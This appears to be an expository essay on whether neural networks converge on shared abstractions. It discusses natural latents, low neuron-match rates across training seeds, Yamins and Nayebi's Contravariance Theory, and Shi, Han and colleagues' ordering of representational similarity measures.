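Two runs of a good language model come close to satisfying the assumption of equal predictions. It is harder to say which part of a network, if any, satisfies mediation. In a recurrent model such as Mamba, the internal state fairly clearly does. The model generates each token from this state, so the state halfway through a text contains everything about the first half that can affect the second. A reader can usually tell from either half whether a text is in French or English. The theorem therefore implies that in every seed that predicts text well, this state determines the language.

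This prediction about repeated runs is very safe, because the state could satisfy it by storing the entire first half, just as Bob could memorize the first batch of flips. The theorem guarantees that the information is present, but it doesn't guarantee that the model has formed a compact concept of French.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how a model encodes the information. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the extreme example of a one-way permutation, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If one run stored an abstraction after scrambling it this way, it would have the same information as the other run, but no feasible method could read it out. They argue that a complete theory has to address representation, because people who expect convergence to make AI safer expect the abstractions to be recognizably the same and easy to translate.

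Another difficulty is that a natural latent depends on how one divides the world into observations. In a variation on an example from Chan, Lang and Jenner, two particles are either both near position +1 or both near −1, with a little Gaussian noise in each position. Either particle's position reveals which side they are on, so the side is a natural latent. The same system can also be described by the particles' midpoint and the gap between them. If the noise is independent and has equal variance for the two particles, the midpoint and gap are independent. They then have no information in common, so the side is no longer a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents agree on a division.

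The 2025 theorem starts with agents that already have their latents, so it doesn't explain why training would produce natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it. These reasons are plausible, but neither is a theorem about gradient descent. In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner noted that no theorem yet showed that any kind of selection leads learners to the same abstractions, and the 2025 theorem doesn't show this either.

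### What mismatched neurons could mean

Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons in their language models clearly match across runs, but this need not refute the whole hypothesis. The neurons of two runs should match if the world supplies a discrete set of abstractions, every good learner acquires the same ones, and a large network gives each of them its own neuron. Since most neurons don't clearly match, at least one of these premises must be false. The premise about neurons is the weakest, because superposition rules it out for any layer that represents more features than it has neurons.

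Comparing neurons across runs can provide evidence about the natural abstraction hypothesis, even though the theorem about natural latents concerns information and neurons are only one way to encode it. If matching neurons would support the hypothesis, mismatched neurons are weak evidence against it. Suppose someone thinks that neurons would match with probability 30 percent if the hypothesis were true and 10 percent if it were false. If they start from even odds, a match would raise their confidence in the hypothesis to 75 percent, and a mismatch would lower it to 44 percent.

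A more moderate reading, which fits the evidence best, is that the mismatch counts only against the claim that single neurons represent abstractions. It doesn't refute even that claim, because the few neurons that recur might be the ones that represent natural abstractions, while the others represent details peculiar to one run. An average over all neurons can't rule this out. A better test would list concepts first, then check whether each run has a single neuron for each of them. The universal neurons for negation and for places in Canada suggest that a few concepts would pass.

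### Retreating to a coarser level

One objection to the moderate reading is that it makes the hypothesis impossible to refute if agreement at any level counts as success. If neurons don't match, the hypothesis's defenders can look for agreement in dictionary features, then in subspaces, then in the geometry of whole layers, and finally in the networks' outputs, where any two accurate networks must largely agree.

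Chan, Lang and Jenner include a summary by Jan Kirchner of how brains differ between species. Orientation pinwheels, an arrangement of cells in the primary visual cortex, occur in some animals but not others. Kirchner concludes that universality in biology means shared broad principles rather than exact copies of each feature. He may well be right, but it is hard to say what difference between two brains would count against universality on this view.

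One answer is to require trained networks to agree more than untrained ones do. Coarse measures can fail this test because untrained networks often agree at coarse levels too. Stitching at early layers does badly, since an untrained sender works almost as well as a trained one. Stable SAE features do better, because most of them disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights. But comparing against untrained networks only removes agreement that comes from the architecture and the starting weights. Two trained runs also share an objective and often the same labels, which alone could make them agree.

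The other part of the answer is to choose the level before seeing the results, and natural latents suggest how. Suppose researchers simulate a gas in a closed container and train several networks to predict the pressure in one half from the molecules in the other. Before training, they choose a layer, a simple decoder to read the temperature from it, and the largest error they will accept. The hypothesis then predicts that the decoder will succeed in every run and that the layer will keep little information about individual molecules. The prediction about molecules is riskier, since even an untrained network would probably pass on some information about temperature.

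This is close to the experiment Wentworth proposed in 2021 to test for convergence. Two years later, Chan, Lang and Jenner saw the continued lack of major experiments as a worrying sign, because Wentworth considers the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim. They thought ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on the question.

### A theory that predicts matching neurons

*Contravariance Theory*, a 2026 paper by Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi, instead predicts agreement at the most demanding level. Its main purpose is to explain why trained networks resemble brains. The idea is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions to a hard task are more likely to be alike.

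The paper distinguishes weak alignment, in which a linear map plus a constant turns one network's layer into the other's, from strong alignment, in which individual neurons correspond up to order and scale. Weak alignment in one layer allows any choice of axes, but Yamins and Nayebi prove that weak alignment in two adjacent layers does not, because the nonlinearity between them acts on each neuron separately.

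A small example shows why. Let network A have two neurons with inputs z₁ and z₂, and let one neuron of network B have the input z₁ + z₂. Before the nonlinearity, B's neuron is a linear function of A's. Suppose that it still is after a ReLU, so that for some numbers a, b and c,

ReLU(z₁ + z₂) = a · ReLU(z₁) + b · ReLU(z₂) + c

Setting both inputs to 0 gives c = 0. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then give a = 1 and b = 1. But for the input (1, −1), the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. No linear map works, so if the next layer uses B's neuron, the two networks will disagree there.

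The argument applies only to neurons that the task really uses. For a ReLU, this means that the neuron is switched on for some inputs and off for others, and that the next layer gives it some weight. Let m be the smallest number of used neurons with which a network of this design can solve the task to a given accuracy, and let d be the number of neurons in the layer. If both adjacent layers are exactly weakly aligned, then

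share of neurons with an exact counterpart ≥ m/d

If a task needs at least 60 used neurons in a layer of 100, at least 60 percent of the neurons have counterparts. For an easier task that needs only 5, the guarantee falls to 5 percent. A companion result, called zippering in the paper, shows that weak alignment at the final layer alone implies weak alignment at all earlier layers, again for minimal solutions to hard tasks. Approximate versions of both results allow for small errors.

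The low match rates in language models don't contradict these theorems, because those models probably don't meet their conditions. Nelson and colleagues found considerable error between two seeds even after applying the best linear map, and large networks may have many more neurons than their task requires. The theory gives some reason to expect better matches between smaller networks, which are closer to the minimum size for their task. The only evidence so far doesn't support this, since Brown and colleagues found that agreement between neurons hardly changed as they made networks up to 32 times wider. However, the theorems provide only a lower bound, and even the narrowest of those networks may have been far from minimal.

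Yamins and Nayebi also draw a broader conclusion, that hard tasks have few minimal solutions and that convergence is therefore probably inevitable. Modular addition gives a reason to doubt this, because it shows that symmetry in a task can undo the effect of difficulty. When the modulus is 113, all 56 frequencies are equivalent, so a network that uses five of them could use any of about 3.8 million equally good sets. A larger modulus makes the task harder in one sense, but it increases the number of solutions. The example doesn't conflict with the theorems, since networks with different frequencies need not be weakly aligned even at the final layer.

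### Putting the levels in order

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) try to determine which kinds of agreement between models imply other kinds. They were responding to a dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation. Several studies had measured different things in similar models and reached conflicting conclusions.

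They define a criterion as a complete test of agreement. It specifies what to compare, how much difference to tolerate, how many inputs to use, which layers to examine and how to correct for chance. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes it also passes the other. For exact agreement on distances between inputs, part of the order is as follows, from strongest to weakest:

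| What the two networks agree on | Example of a related measure |
|---|---|
| All distances between inputs | Direct comparison of distances |
| All distances, up to an overall scale | Linear CKA |
| The order of all distances | Rank correlation of distances |
| For each input, the order of the others by distance | Comparison of neighbour rankings |
| For each input, which k others are nearest | Nearest-neighbour overlap |

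If three inputs have distances 2, 3 and 4 in one network and 2, 2.5 and 4 in another, the networks agree on the order of the distances but not on the distances themselves. They therefore also agree on everything that order determines, including each input's nearest neighbours and the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Neither of these two properties determines the other, so the kinds of agreement cannot all be ranked from weakest to strongest.

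This ordering limits the retreat to coarser levels by making explicit what is lost at each step. Agreement on neighbours is a weaker claim than agreement on distances, so evidence for the first can't later count as evidence for the second. The choice of baseline should be just as explicit. For one family of language models, Shi, Han and colleagues found that CKA with vision models rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.68. After a standard correction for chance, applied to the best score over all pairs of layers, the correlation for the same representations became −0.85.

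For repeated training, they ask how often two independent runs pass a given criterion. In their experiments, they count agreement as reliable if the data show with 95 percent confidence that more than 90 percent of pairs pass. They fixed the tolerances in advance.

Their clearest results are for a linear autoencoder, which reconstructs its input x as WEx. Stretching a feature in the encoder E and shrinking the corresponding weight in W leaves the output unchanged, so the task doesn't determine the geometry of the features. Two runs can therefore reconstruct the data equally well and still have a low CKA.

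With ordinary gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size, and none of 500 did in the limit of infinite data. With weight decay, which penalizes large weights, runs agreed reliably on all three from 4,096 examples upwards. This is because a stretched feature and its shrunken partner have a larger sum of squared weights than a balanced pair. If the two weights must multiply to 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for a balanced pair and 9 + 1/9 ≈ 9.1 for weights of 3 and 1/3. From 4,096 examples upwards, runs also agreed reliably on a suitably defined subspace, with or without weight decay.

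Changing the training objective can change the distances a learner assigns between inputs while preserving their order. Shi, Han and colleagues studied two contrastive objectives, which train a learner to place related inputs close together. In an idealized model, learners with the two objectives recover the same relation between inputs but convert it into distances differently. On eight test inputs, none of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the exact order of all distances with 268 million examples or fewer, but 94 did with 17 billion. Even with more data, all 96 pairs still disagreed on the distances themselves.

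Ordinary networks followed these predictions only in part. In image classifiers with weight decay, the inputs to the output layer (after removing directions that the task doesn't determine) matched in distances and neighbours in all 96 pairs of runs with 250,000 training images. But they also matched in neighbours in all 96 pairs without weight decay, which the researchers had not expected. For the two contrastive objectives, none of the 64 pairs of networks matched even in neighbours. The researchers had recorded their predictions beforehand, so these results count as failed predictions, and the theory can't yet reliably predict which levels will match in a new network.

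Shi, Han and colleagues compared four pairs of Pythia-410M language models that differed only in seed. They measured how much each input's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between the two models in a pair, while increasing the number of inputs from 256 to 16,384. With more inputs the nearest neighbours lie closer, so the test becomes finer. The overlap between seeds barely changed, while the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 9.1 to 0.85 percent. Pythia models with different seeds therefore seem to share fairly fine local structure, not just a rough sorting of inputs into topics.

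Shi, Han and colleagues expect SAEs to resemble their linear autoencoder. If so, starting weights and regularization would largely determine whether individual directions recur across runs, but would have less effect on whether the subspaces containing them recur. The researchers offer this as an analogy and have not tested it.

### When agreement comes from the recipe

The autoencoder results also show that agreement between seeds may reveal little about the world. The data and the best possible reconstruction were the same with and without weight decay. With weight decay, every run arrived at the same geometry because the penalty selected it. A researcher who had trained only with weight decay might have wrongly concluded that the data determine the geometry.

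The architecture can have a similar influence. Yamins and Nayebi note that networks with random weights often predict brain activity substantially better than chance, though usually less well than trained networks. Two learners can therefore resemble each other to some degree before either has learned anything.

A shared task may also affect which concepts learners form. In the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who picture a third island beside their route and follow its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, although it was sometimes imaginary. The navigators found maps drawn from above very hard to understand. Both groups knew about islands, stars and boats, but their tools and methods had given them different concepts. Two runs of one training recipe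 have the same tools and the same task, so comparing them can't reveal such differences.

Agreement between seeds is therefore only weak support for convergence across learners in general. Comparisons across different training setups are more informative, such as the one between Pythia and Mamba, which have different architectures. But both models learned from the same text with the same objective, and people wrote most of that text, so it already reflects human concepts. As another comment on Wentworth's post points out, training a system to predict English captions for pictures rewards it for learning the abstractions of English, whether or not they are natural.
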